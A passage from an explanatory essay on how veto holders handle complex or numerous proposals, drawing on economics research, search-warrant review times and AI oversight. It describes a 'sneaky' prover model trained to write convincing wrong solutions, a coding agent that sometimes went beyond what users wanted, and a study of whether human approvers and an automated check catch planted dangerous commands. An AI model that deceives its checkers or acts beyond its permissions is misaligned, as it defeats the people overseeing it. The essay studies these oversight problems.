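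In an invented example, she misreads easy products 5% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. A designer who adds complexity produces a hard product 60% of the time, and one who removes it does so 40% of the time. She accepts any product she considers at least 50% likely to be good. The table of acceptance rates shows how her decision depends on her prior.

| Her prior | Good, easy | Good, hard | Bad, easy | Bad, hard | Who adds complexity |
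|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% | Nobody |
| 50% | 95% | 80% | 5% | 20% | Designers of bad products |
| 90% | 95% | 100% | 5% | 100% | Everybody |

With a 10% prior that a product is good, she refuses every hard product, because even a favourable reading of one isn't reliable enough to change her mind. All designers therefore simplify, including those with bad products, who can succeed only if she misreads a clear one. With a 90% prior, a hard product that looks bad to her is still 69% likely to be good, so she accepts it. Even an honest designer then adds complexity, to avoid the 5% chance that she misreads a clear product and refuses it.

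Complexity is a sign of low quality only in the middle case, where a complex product is 40% likely to be good instead of 50%. In the other two cases all designers make the same choice, so she learns nothing from it. Complexity is never a sign of high quality, because Asriyan and colleagues prove that designers never complicate good products while simplifying bad ones. A designer always has more to gain from a misreading when the product is bad.

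Her prior also has to match what designers make. If her prior were that 90% of products are good, she would accept 98% of good products and 62% of bad ones. A designer who earned twice as much from bad products would then make only bad ones, and her prior would be wrong. With a prior of 50%, she would accept 89% of good products and 14% of bad ones. He would then make only good ones, and her prior would again be wrong. In equilibrium, the share of good products is between 50% and 90%, at the point where both kinds are equally profitable for him.

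This leads Asriyan and colleagues to several predictions:

- If the status quo gets worse, products become worse and more complex, because she accepts more readily.
- If the designer's interests move close enough to hers, products become better but also more complex, because she trusts him more and reads less critically.
- A few honest designers make no difference. If 60% of products would have been good anyway, up to 60% of designers can be honest before average quality rises, because the others respond by making more bad products.

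Asriyan and colleagues connect the first prediction to work by Gratton and colleagues, who found that Italian politicians proposed worse and more complex laws when the bureaucracy was less effective and the politicians expected a short legislative session. Both conditions could make the status quo harmful and reform urgent. But Gratton and colleagues attributed the pattern to voters learning less in such periods about which politicians are competent, and the pattern fits either explanation.

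### Hidden costs that rivals leave hidden

Competition helps the veto holder in this model. If she can easily find another designer, her outside option improves, and products become better and simpler. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why competition may not help when some buyers fail to notice that something is missing.

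They study shrouding, which means hiding part of a product's cost, such as the price of a printer's ink. Firms would gain nothing by hiding a price from rational buyers, who would assume that an unmentioned price is high, but myopic buyers don't think about ink at all.

Suppose a printer costs $100 to make, and its maker earns $60 on ink from each myopic buyer. Half of all buyers are myopic. The rest spend $10 worth of time and trouble avoiding the expensive ink. On average, the maker earns $30 on ink per printer, so competition pushes the printer's price down to $70. The total comes to $130 for a myopic buyer and $80 for a careful one, counting the time and trouble.

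Now an honest rival offers a printer for $100 with ink at cost, and advertises what the other firms charge for ink. A myopic buyer who sees the advertisement learns that she can either pay the rival $100 or buy the $70 printer, avoid its ink and spend $80 in all. She buys the $70 printer, so the rival gains no customer by informing her. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and it persists even if advertising is free.

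With these numbers, the scheme works only if more than one buyer in six is myopic. If only one in ten were, the printer would cost $94 and careful buyers would spend $104, so they would switch to the honest firm.

Sarver (2024) stresses in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture notes on the model, that inefficient contracts can persist even when competition leaves firms with no profit, as in this example. Careful buyers have little reason to object, since their printers are partly paid for by myopic buyers. A veto holder who hasn't spotted a hidden cost therefore can't count on a rival proposer, or on better-informed people in her position, to point it out.

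### Receivers who aren't suspicious enough

Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and he can either prove it or say nothing. If buyers took silence to mean an average quality of 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 would speak up. Silence would then mean 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 would speak up too, and so on until only those with a 1 stayed silent. A proposal the veto holder can't follow is about as useful to her as silence, and a proposer with good news usually has reason to make it clear. She should therefore treat obscurity as bad news, unless she already trusts the proposer so much that he expects her to approve without understanding.

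Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument about silence in a two-person laboratory game. Senders revealed favourable information but withheld less favourable information. According to a summary in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, this was a sensible response because receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence when they got no immediate feedback on earlier rounds. Many veto holders also lack immediate feedback, because they find out years later, if ever, what a proposer left out.

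In *Complex Disclosure*, the same three researchers no longer let senders stay silent. Senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. A sender whose number was 7, for instance, could report "7" or a long column of positive and negative numbers that added up to 7. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and profited from them because receivers made systematic mistakes in working them out.

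The experiment couldn't show why. Receivers may not have considered why a sender would make a report complex, or they may have overestimated how well they could process it. A warning that complex reports tend to carry bad news could help receivers who had never thought about the sender's motives, but those who are sure they have understood the report may see no need for it.

### What savers paid for complexity

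Célérier and Vallée looked for the same behaviour in a real market. They analysed the descriptions of 53,541 products like Jayanne 4. Banks sold these products to households in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, for a total of about €1.45 trillion. Célérier and Vallée measured complexity mainly by counting the separate features in the formula that determines what the saver gets. The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity rose by more than 15% over the period.

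Célérier and Vallée estimated what 141 products tied to the same share index were worth when issued and compared this with their prices. The bank's undisclosed margin averaged 0.76% a year, and each extra feature added 0.34 percentage points. The fees that banks disclosed didn't vary with complexity. Savers therefore paid for complexity through the undisclosed margin, where they were unlikely to look, as Gabaix and Laibson would predict. Célérier and Vallée suggest that a 2007 European rule requiring banks to disclose their fees may have encouraged them to move more of the cost into the formula.

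They also found that products became more complex when interest rates were low. This fits Asriyan and colleagues' prediction about a worse status quo, because low rates reduce what a saver earns on her deposits if she refuses the product. But a rational veto holder shouldn't do worse on average by accepting than by refusing, and these savers apparently did. Products that had matured returned an average of 2% a year before disclosed fees, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment would have earned. Some of this shortfall may have been bad luck, because the period included the 2008 crash, but the margins don't depend on how markets moved afterwards.

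It is less clear that banks aimed complex products at the people least able to understand them. Célérier and Vallée emphasise that savings banks, whose customers tend to have low or middle incomes, sold products with 0.24 more features than commercial banks did. But private banks, which serve the wealthy, also sold products with 0.20 more features than commercial banks did.

In the published version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), Célérier and Vallée conclude that complexity is a by-product of competing for savers who want high returns, so obscurity may not have been the banks' main purpose either. A bank that advertises 8% when interest rates are below 4% has to add conditions under which it won't pay 8%. In *Financial Innovation and Stock Market Participation* (2015), Calvet, Célérier and colleagues found signs that such products led more Swedish households to invest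 in shares. Savers who would otherwise have left everything in a deposit account may have gained, even after paying a hidden margin.

### AI answers that people struggle to check

An AI system's answers can become hard to follow without anybody intending it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to solve grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but people with limited time found its written solutions harder to evaluate.

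To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They told a larger model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. Its reward was highest when it convinced the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with an incorrect one in the sneaky role. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the cycle. Ideally, the helpful prover would end up producing only correct solutions, the verifier would accept them all, and no prover of the same type could convince it to accept an incorrect one.

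Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had served as a judge in training. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

Meanwhile, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions because its mistakes became subtler. This matters for AI systems trained to win people's approval. They gain nothing extra by being wrong, but when they can't find the right answer, a convincing wrong one may win the same approval. But training for persuasiveness doesn't have to mislead people. Kirchner and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues in which models trained only to persuade helped non-expert judges.

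The method needs problems with known answers, at least for training. Grade-school maths problems have them, but it is uncertain how far the result would apply to proposals that don't, such as a merger before a board or a new law before a legislature.

### Refusing what can't be explained

In the earlier example, a veto holder does worse by refusing everything she finds hard to understand than by following her own reading. Suppose that half of 100 products are good, and that a good one is worth 1 to her and a bad one −1. If she follows her own reading, she accepts 44.5 good products and 7 bad ones on average, for a net gain of 37.5. If she refuses every hard product, all designers simplify, and she accepts 28.5 good products and 1.5 bad ones on average, for a net gain of 27. She gains less because 20 of the good products are hard to read even after their designers have done their best, so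 she refuses them.

The rule can be much better for her if it changes what designers make. Suppose a designer chooses the quality of his product and earns ten times as much from a bad one if it is accepted. Under the rule, good products are accepted 57% of the time and bad ones 3%. He can therefore expect to earn 57 from a good product for every 30 from a bad one, so he makes only good ones, and she gains 57. Without the rule, he makes so many bad products that she gains nothing on average from accepting hard-to-understand ones. Only about 27% of products are good, and she gains 14 overall.

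The rule will be hard for her to keep, because once all products are good, she will want to accept the ones that are hard to understand too. A regulator can enforce it for her. Norway banned the sale of structured products to ordinary savers in 2008, and in 2010 France limited the formula to three features if savers could lose their capital. Such a rule can be crude. Savers could lose everything in Fixeo, which Crédit Agricole sold that year, yet it met the French limit because it had exactly three features. Jayanne 4 would have escaped the limit because it guaranteed savers' capital.

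Refusing complex proposals also discards information that some readers could have used. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, Aghamolla and Smith (2022) note that managers sometimes write complex reports to obscure bad results and sometimes to tell investors more. They find that complexity doesn't simply rise as a company's results get worse.

With AI systems, the veto holder can sometimes ask for a simpler version of a proposal and see how much performance is lost. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a list-sorting program that an AI system might write to be very fast but almost unreadable. The veto holder could time it against a readable version and decide whether the extra speed is worth the risk of an error she can't see. She would still have to check the readable version. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, a model trained to write convincing wrong solutions, always showed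 its working, so a rule that required only an explanation would not have stopped it.

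## Approving more than anyone can read

A veto holder may be able to understand any proposal she studies but not have time to study them all. Aghion and Tirole counted overload among the conditions that move control to the agent. The veto holder has to decide how closely to read each proposal before she knows what is in it.

Economists use the term *rational inattention* for choosing how closely to look when looking takes effort, which can mean not looking at all. Christopher Sims introduced the idea around 2000. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay worked out what it implies for choices between separate options, such as accepting or refusing.

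### When it pays not to read

Matějka and McKay measure uncertainty by its entropy, which is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the possibilities. Entropy is 0 for someone who is sure whether a proposal is good or bad, and 0.69 for someone who thinks the two are equally likely. Reading lowers the veto holder's entropy, and each unit of reduction lowers her payoff by λ. It is as if she could ask any yes-or-no questions she liked, with each one lowering her payoff by the same amount.

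Suppose a proposal is worth *v* to her and refusing it is worth 0. If she approves a share *p* of all proposals, her best strategy is to approve one worth *v* with probability

*p*e^(*v*/λ) / (*p*e^(*v*/λ) + 1 − *p*).

When attention takes almost no effort, the veto holder almost always approves proposals that would benefit her and refuses the rest. As λ rises, her decision is influenced less by the proposal's true value and more by *p*, which depends on what she believed before reading.

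Suppose that 97% of proposals are worth +1 to the veto holder and 3% are worth −10. If she approves them all unread, she gets 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67 per proposal on average. With perfect knowledge she would veto the bad ones and avoid the 0.30 loss, so reading can be worth at most 0.30 per proposal on average.

To find her best *p*, Matějka and McKay maximise the average of λ log(*p*e^(*v*/λ) + 1 − *p*). Starting from *p* = 1, where she approves everything, she gains by refusing a few proposals only if the average of e^(−*v*/λ) is more than 1. She therefore stops reading altogether when

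0.97e^(−1/λ) + 0.03e^(10/λ) ≤ 1,

which happens once λ reaches about 5.3. At that price, a question with two equally likely answers costs her 0.69 × 5.3, or about 3.7, which is more than three good proposals are worth. The table shows what she does at lower prices.

| Cost of attention (λ) | Bad proposals refused | Good proposals refused | All proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.8% | 95.3% |
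| 2 | 92% | 4.3% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 5.1% | 93.0% |
| 4 | 39% | 3.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 9% | 1.1% | 98.6% |
| 5.33 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The veto holder approves 93% of proposals whether λ is 2 or 3, but she approves about four times as many bad ones when it is 3. As with company boards, the approval rate is a poor measure of how well she judges.

### A proposer who is usually right

Suppose λ is 3 and the proposer improves, so that 1% of his proposals are bad instead of 3%. Before, the veto holder refused 68% of the bad ones, so about 0.97 in every 100 proposals were bad and got through. Now she has no reason to read, so one in every 100 is bad and gets through, and she is no safer than before.

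As long as the veto holder reads at all, the share of bad proposals among those she approves depends on the stakes and on λ, but not on how good the proposer is. At λ = 3 that share is 1.04%, and she stops reading once less than 1.04% of the proposals he sends are bad. She still benefits when he improves, because she spends less time reading and refuses fewer good proposals.

A proposer who profits from bad proposals can exploit this, because at λ = 4 up to 1.9% of his proposals can be bad before she has any reason to read them. If she expected a fifth of his proposals to be bad, she would refuse them all unread once λ reached about 5.2.

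Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on how they measure the cost of information. In their model, the veto holder can get exactly the fact she needs, while a real one may have to read ten pages to find it. The model also assumes she knows how many proposals are bad. If the share of bad proposals rose from 3% to 10%, approving them unread would be worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average, and she ought to stop. But if she never reads any, she may not find out that the share has risen until the damage appears.

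### Search warrants in Utah

American police often need a judge's approval before they search a home or a phone. An officer submits a sworn statement, or affidavit, explaining why he expects to find evidence of a crime, and the judge can approve the warrant, narrow it or refuse it. Utah's electronic system records when the judge opens an application and when she decides. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records to time the reviews of 33,465 applications submitted between March 2017 and January 2020.

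The judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within a minute. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell, notes that the approval rates fall to 90% and 97% if one counts applications that officers withdrew before a judge could review them.

The median affidavit was 979 words long. Someone reading at 350 words a minute, well above the average adult's 238, would need 2 minutes and 48 seconds to read it. The median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds, including the time to issue the warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the warrants they approved. Long affidavits took hardly any more time than short ones, with a correlation of 0.07 between length and approval time.

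Judges told the researchers that some applications need little reading, especially the nearly identical requests to test the blood of suspected drunk drivers. But leaving those requests out raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Quick approvals also predate electronic filing. In a study published in 1985, observers timed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

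Refusals took a median of almost seven minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if nothing looks unusual. This fits rational inattention. In the example with λ = 3, the veto holder starts by estimating a 3% chance that a proposal is bad. She approves it if her estimate falls to 1% and refuses it if her estimate rises to 29%, so refusing takes much more evidence.

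A high approval rate could also mean that officers know what judges will refuse and don't ask for it. The differences between judges suggest this is only part of the explanation. A rota decides which judge is on call, so judges in the same district should see similar applications. Yet some were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than their colleagues, and some took seven times as long. Unless the applications differed more than expected, some judges approved warrants that others would have refused. In a random sample of approved warrants, the researchers also found some that were unconstitutionally vague, rested on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors the judge had missed.

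De Figueiredo and colleagues list four main limits of their study:

- They could read only the approved applications, because the state doesn't keep the others for long.
- Nobody knows how long a review ought to take, or what share of applications deserves approval.
- The recorded times are upper limits, since the clock also runs while a judge edits the warrant.
- The records may contain errors. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, though the researchers found no sign that this restarted the clock.

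Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out problems with the method and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers hadn't made the corrections it suggested. It put the average review time at about 12 minutes. The judiciary didn't specify the inaccuracies in the quoted statement.

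The 12-minute average doesn't contradict the median of three minutes. Half of the judges' reviews could still have taken three minutes or less, because a few applications left open for hours can raise an average a lot. De Figueiredo and colleagues' own average fell from nearly 23 minutes to nine when they removed the 17 longest reviews.

It may be sensible for a judge to read search warrant applications quickly, because she also decides on bail, arrest warrants and protective orders during the same shift. But a bad warrant mainly harms the person whose home the police search. The judge who approved the search of Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, where police shot her dead in March 2020, reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes. A careful reader could have noticed that the affidavit contained little or no evidence to justify entering without knocking. False statements in an affidavit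 are harder to catch, however long the judge spends on it.

### Permission requests from a coding agent

People who use AI agents can face far more requests than a judge does. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

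The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. This suggests that they do pay attention when a decision is rare and covers a lot of work. But a user can reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different design, so the gap between 39% and 3% overstates how much more carefully people read plans.

To find out whether users were missing dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which part of their behaviour was being studied. In each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

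Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the request. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Later refusals may have been rarer because fifty harmless requests gave testers good reason to expect another harmless one, or because the testers were tired. The results don't separate the two explanations.

Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated check, an AI model that approves or blocks each action in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Of the 116 commands it let through, the testers had caught six. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the check alone.

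Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that users could safely let the agent work without interruption. The testers also had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk, although they knew they were being evaluated. Even so, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and 86% of the testers approved them. Ordinary users are unlikely to catch most of the subtler dangerous commands.

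The check may not block 89% of dangerous commands in real work. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high, and it still recommends that people review major changes to live systems themselves.

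In August, Anthropic began making the check the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. Under this arrangement, users depend on one company for both the agent and the check, and they get less practice reading commands.

### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy is to ask the veto holder about fewer, more important proposals. In Matějka and McKay's model, multiplying all the payoffs by three has the same effect as dividing λ by three. A veto holder with a λ of 6 reads nothing in the earlier example, but she would refuse 92% of the bad proposals if the payoffs were three times as large.

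Simply bundling small proposals doesn't achieve this. Suppose the proposer puts ten of the proposals from the example into one package. A package with one bad item is worth 9 − 10 = −1, so refusing it saves her 1, whereas refusing the bad item alone would have saved 10. On average, perfect knowledge would save her 3 on ten separate proposals but only about 0.7 on the package, because she can't reject one item and keep the rest. A larger decision is useful when its parts depend on one another, as the steps of a plan often do, or when she can send it back for changes.

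Approving a plan also doesn't settle whether each later command is safe. In Claude Code, the automated check screens the commands, and the user takes over again if it blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session. This saves the user's attention for sessions where something seems wrong.

Having her read everything the check has passed would be much less useful. If 3% of proposals were bad and the check removed 89% of those, only about 0.3% of the proposals that reached her would be bad, and she would stop reading at a λ of about 2.1 instead of 5.3. An extra check can be worth having, but it gives the person who reviews after it less reason to read.

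### Random inspection and planted tests

A judge could give every twentieth warrant an hour in the time it takes to give every warrant three minutes. In an hour, the judge might find a false statement that nobody could catch in three minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest occasional random audits of judges' warrants and officers' affidavits.

Inspecting one proposal in 20 can be enough to deter a proposer from making bad ones on purpose, as long as he loses more than 19 times as much when he is exposed as he gains when one gets through. Inspections won't deter honest mistakes by an officer or an AI agent, and they will catch only one in 20. But they show how common mistakes are, which the veto holder needs to know before she can safely approve anything unread. If 3% of proposals are bad, she will find one or two in 50 inspections, and if the share has risen to 10%, she will find about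 five.

An audit after the search comes too late for the person whose door the police have broken down, so it makes more sense to review the most dangerous warrants more closely beforehand. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest requiring a police chief or prosecutor to review certain types of warrant first, or having a panel of magistrates decide on them.

Planted tests work by giving the veto holder more bad proposals to find. Suppose λ is 3 and only one proposal in 100 is bad, so she reads nothing. Her employer then adds two fake bad proposals to every 100 real ones and fines her 10 for each fake she approves. Almost 3% of what she sees is now bad, and she refuses about two-thirds of the bad proposals, including the real ones, because she can't tell them from the fakes.

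But she also refuses 5% of the good proposals, and she loses more by reading than she gains. The real proposals she approves are worth 90.8 per 100 instead of 89, but she loses 11.6 to the extra reading. For her own interests alone, she was right not to read. The tests are worthwhile only if each bad proposal does more than about 25 of damage in total, including harm to other people. That could easily be true of search warrants, or of commands that might delete a company's data.

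### Limits on submissions

Another way to protect the veto holder's attention is to limit how much anyone can send her. Scientific conferences have begun to do this because AI has made papers much easier to produce. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for 2027. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

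STOC received more submissions than that anyway. Its public list has 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members even if each paper had only one reader. The limit on submissions per author may have reduced the total, but it can't stop the total from rising as more authors submit.

The machine-learning conference ICLR has a similar problem. It limits each author to 20 papers, but fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that the year before. It probably matters more that authors who have never published at a major conference in the field can submit only one paper unless a co-author is qualified to review. About a fifth of the previous year's papers had no author qualified to review. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate.

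By STOC's count, ICLR's submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000. ICLR's organisers admit that the rule could also lead established researchers to add their names to papers they didn't work on. It may also exclude good work, since some of the papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors were excellent.

STOC also makes submitting a paper more demanding. Authors must post their papers publicly under their own names, and one of them must appear in a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. Like the cost of a drug trial in Tetenov's model, these requirements discourage people from submitting work that has little chance. The video also gives reviewers something they can judge quickly. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

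The video shows whether an author understands the proof, not whether the proof is correct. STOC allows authors to use AI if they disclose any substantial use, so an author could submit a correct and important proof that an AI found and then fail to explain it. The organisers accept this risk because they want speakers who can answer questions about their work. A hospital or a court that only needs the right answer would have less reason to reject such a proposal.

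## When checking a proposal is easier than producing it

A conference reviewer can often check a proof that she could never have found herself. If every proposal could be checked this way, a veto holder wouldn't need to match the proposer's ability. She could refuse whatever failed the check, and it wouldn't matter how much more the proposer knew or how biased he was.

### Answers that are quick to check

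Suppose a veto holder wants two whole numbers, both above 1, that multiply to 8,051. She could find them herself by dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 23rd try. If a proposer offers her 83 and 97, she can check them with one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding and checking widens quickly as the numbers get longer. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using computing time equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core, but a laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second.

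In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check. One example is whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes. A proposer can prove that it can by showing the veto holder such a timetable. But if he says that none exists, he may have no short proof to give her.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A veto holder can sometimes check a proposer's answer by asking him questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a man tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him and asks whether she did. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So if she repeats the test 20 times and he is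 always right, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. The same approach lets a verifier check a sum far too long for her to add up. As a small example, the values of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy* for every combination of *x* and *y* equal to 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 0 + 2 + 5 = 7. Suppose the prover falsely says the total is 8.

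1. She asks him to add up over *y* only and give her the result as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 7*x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so he has to invent another, such as 6*x* + 1.
2. She picks a value of *x* at random, say 10. His formula gives 61 and the true one gives 70. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random *x* is very unlikely to hide the lie.
3. He now has to defend the statement that *f*(10, 0) + *f*(10, 1) = 61. She asks for *f*(10, *y*) as a formula in *y*, and he has to lie again, perhaps with 20 + 21*y*.
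4. She picks a random *y*, say 4, and works out *f*(10, 4) = 140 herself. His formula gives 104, so she has caught him.

With 100 variables instead of two, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but she would need only 100 rounds of questions and one calculation of her own. If no variable is squared or raised to a higher power, and she picks each value from a billion possibilities, she would accept a false answer at most one time in ten million. Adi Shamir built on this method in 1990 to prove that a weak verifier can check any answer a computer could reach with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe.

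The verifier finishes by calculating something herself, which she can do only because the original question was an exact formula. A board considering a merger has no such formula, although some researchers hope that debates between AI systems could play a similar role for questions in ordinary language.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the best case for a weak verifier because a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean, the most popular program for this among mathematicians, accepts a proof only if each step follows from its logical rules. The hard part used to be writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced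 that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. A veto holder can now reasonably expect the proposer to supply a proof that a machine can check.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was about polytopes, which are solids with flat faces in any number of dimensions. It said that the number of edges one must follow to get from one corner to another never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that an open online collaboration he ran on the problem in 2010 didn't settle it.

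Huiberts, who works on related problems, accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without looking at the proof because it had passed Lean's check (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The mathematician Benjamin Friedman also believes results checked in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He is right, though this authority is unusually easy to test, since anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check.

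In early December, OpenAI released two disproofs of another famous conjecture, the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Lean had checked only one. The other uses methods that Kim Morrison helped develop, and in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense!" The worry is reasonable, because OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 mathematics papers it released in October over a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

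### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether that statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. The claim is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

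Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon come to light. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. Sometimes the statement is a lesser result than the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

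Just reading the statement can be a big job. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand what Axiom proved take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. Running the check can be hard too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to use one that Anthropic lent him.

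The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For the strictest check, the person who wants the proof writes the statement to be proved herself, in a separate file. A tool then builds the proposed proof in isolation, where it can't tamper with her computer, and confirms that it proves exactly her statement. She still has to trust the tool, Lean's core program and her own wording. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in the core program that could have let false proofs through.

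Even when a statement and its formal proof are correct, the written explanation that comes with them may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the formal proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair or replace the flawed part. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who plans to reuse the written argument could be misled.

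The check also doesn't show whether a result matters. The Hirsch conjecture attracted attention because of the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under constraints, which in theory moves along the edges of a polytope. According to Huiberts, the disproof has limited practical relevance. Real software doesn't follow the edges exactly, and the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. A veto holder deciding whether to pay for such research would need to know this.

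### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that people generalise too readily from problems like factoring. These problems belong to NP, a class defined as the problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, for instance by telling the computer to print "hello" and finish. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Writing is easier here because the writer can stick to programs he understands, while the checker has to deal with whatever program she receives.

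One reply is that the checker doesn't have to judge every program. If someone sends her one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one, she can refuse it and ask for something simpler. She only needs to be able to recognise some good programs. A veto suits this well because she can refuse a proposal without knowing what is wrong with it.

This reply works if there are good proposals that the veto holder can check and the proposer can find them. Wentworth accepts that people can safely delegate work whose important properties are easy to check, but he worries that many important properties aren't. A buyer can measure a chair in the shop, but she may not discover that it hurts her back until she has sat in it for a month. If she chooses chairs only by what she can check, sellers will give her chairs that have the right measurements but may still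 hurt her back.

For software, however, *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone else has proposed. This fits the reply to Wentworth, since a proposer can make his program much easier to check by adding the right statements to it, though the veto holder must still know which statements she needs.

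### One flaw or every flaw

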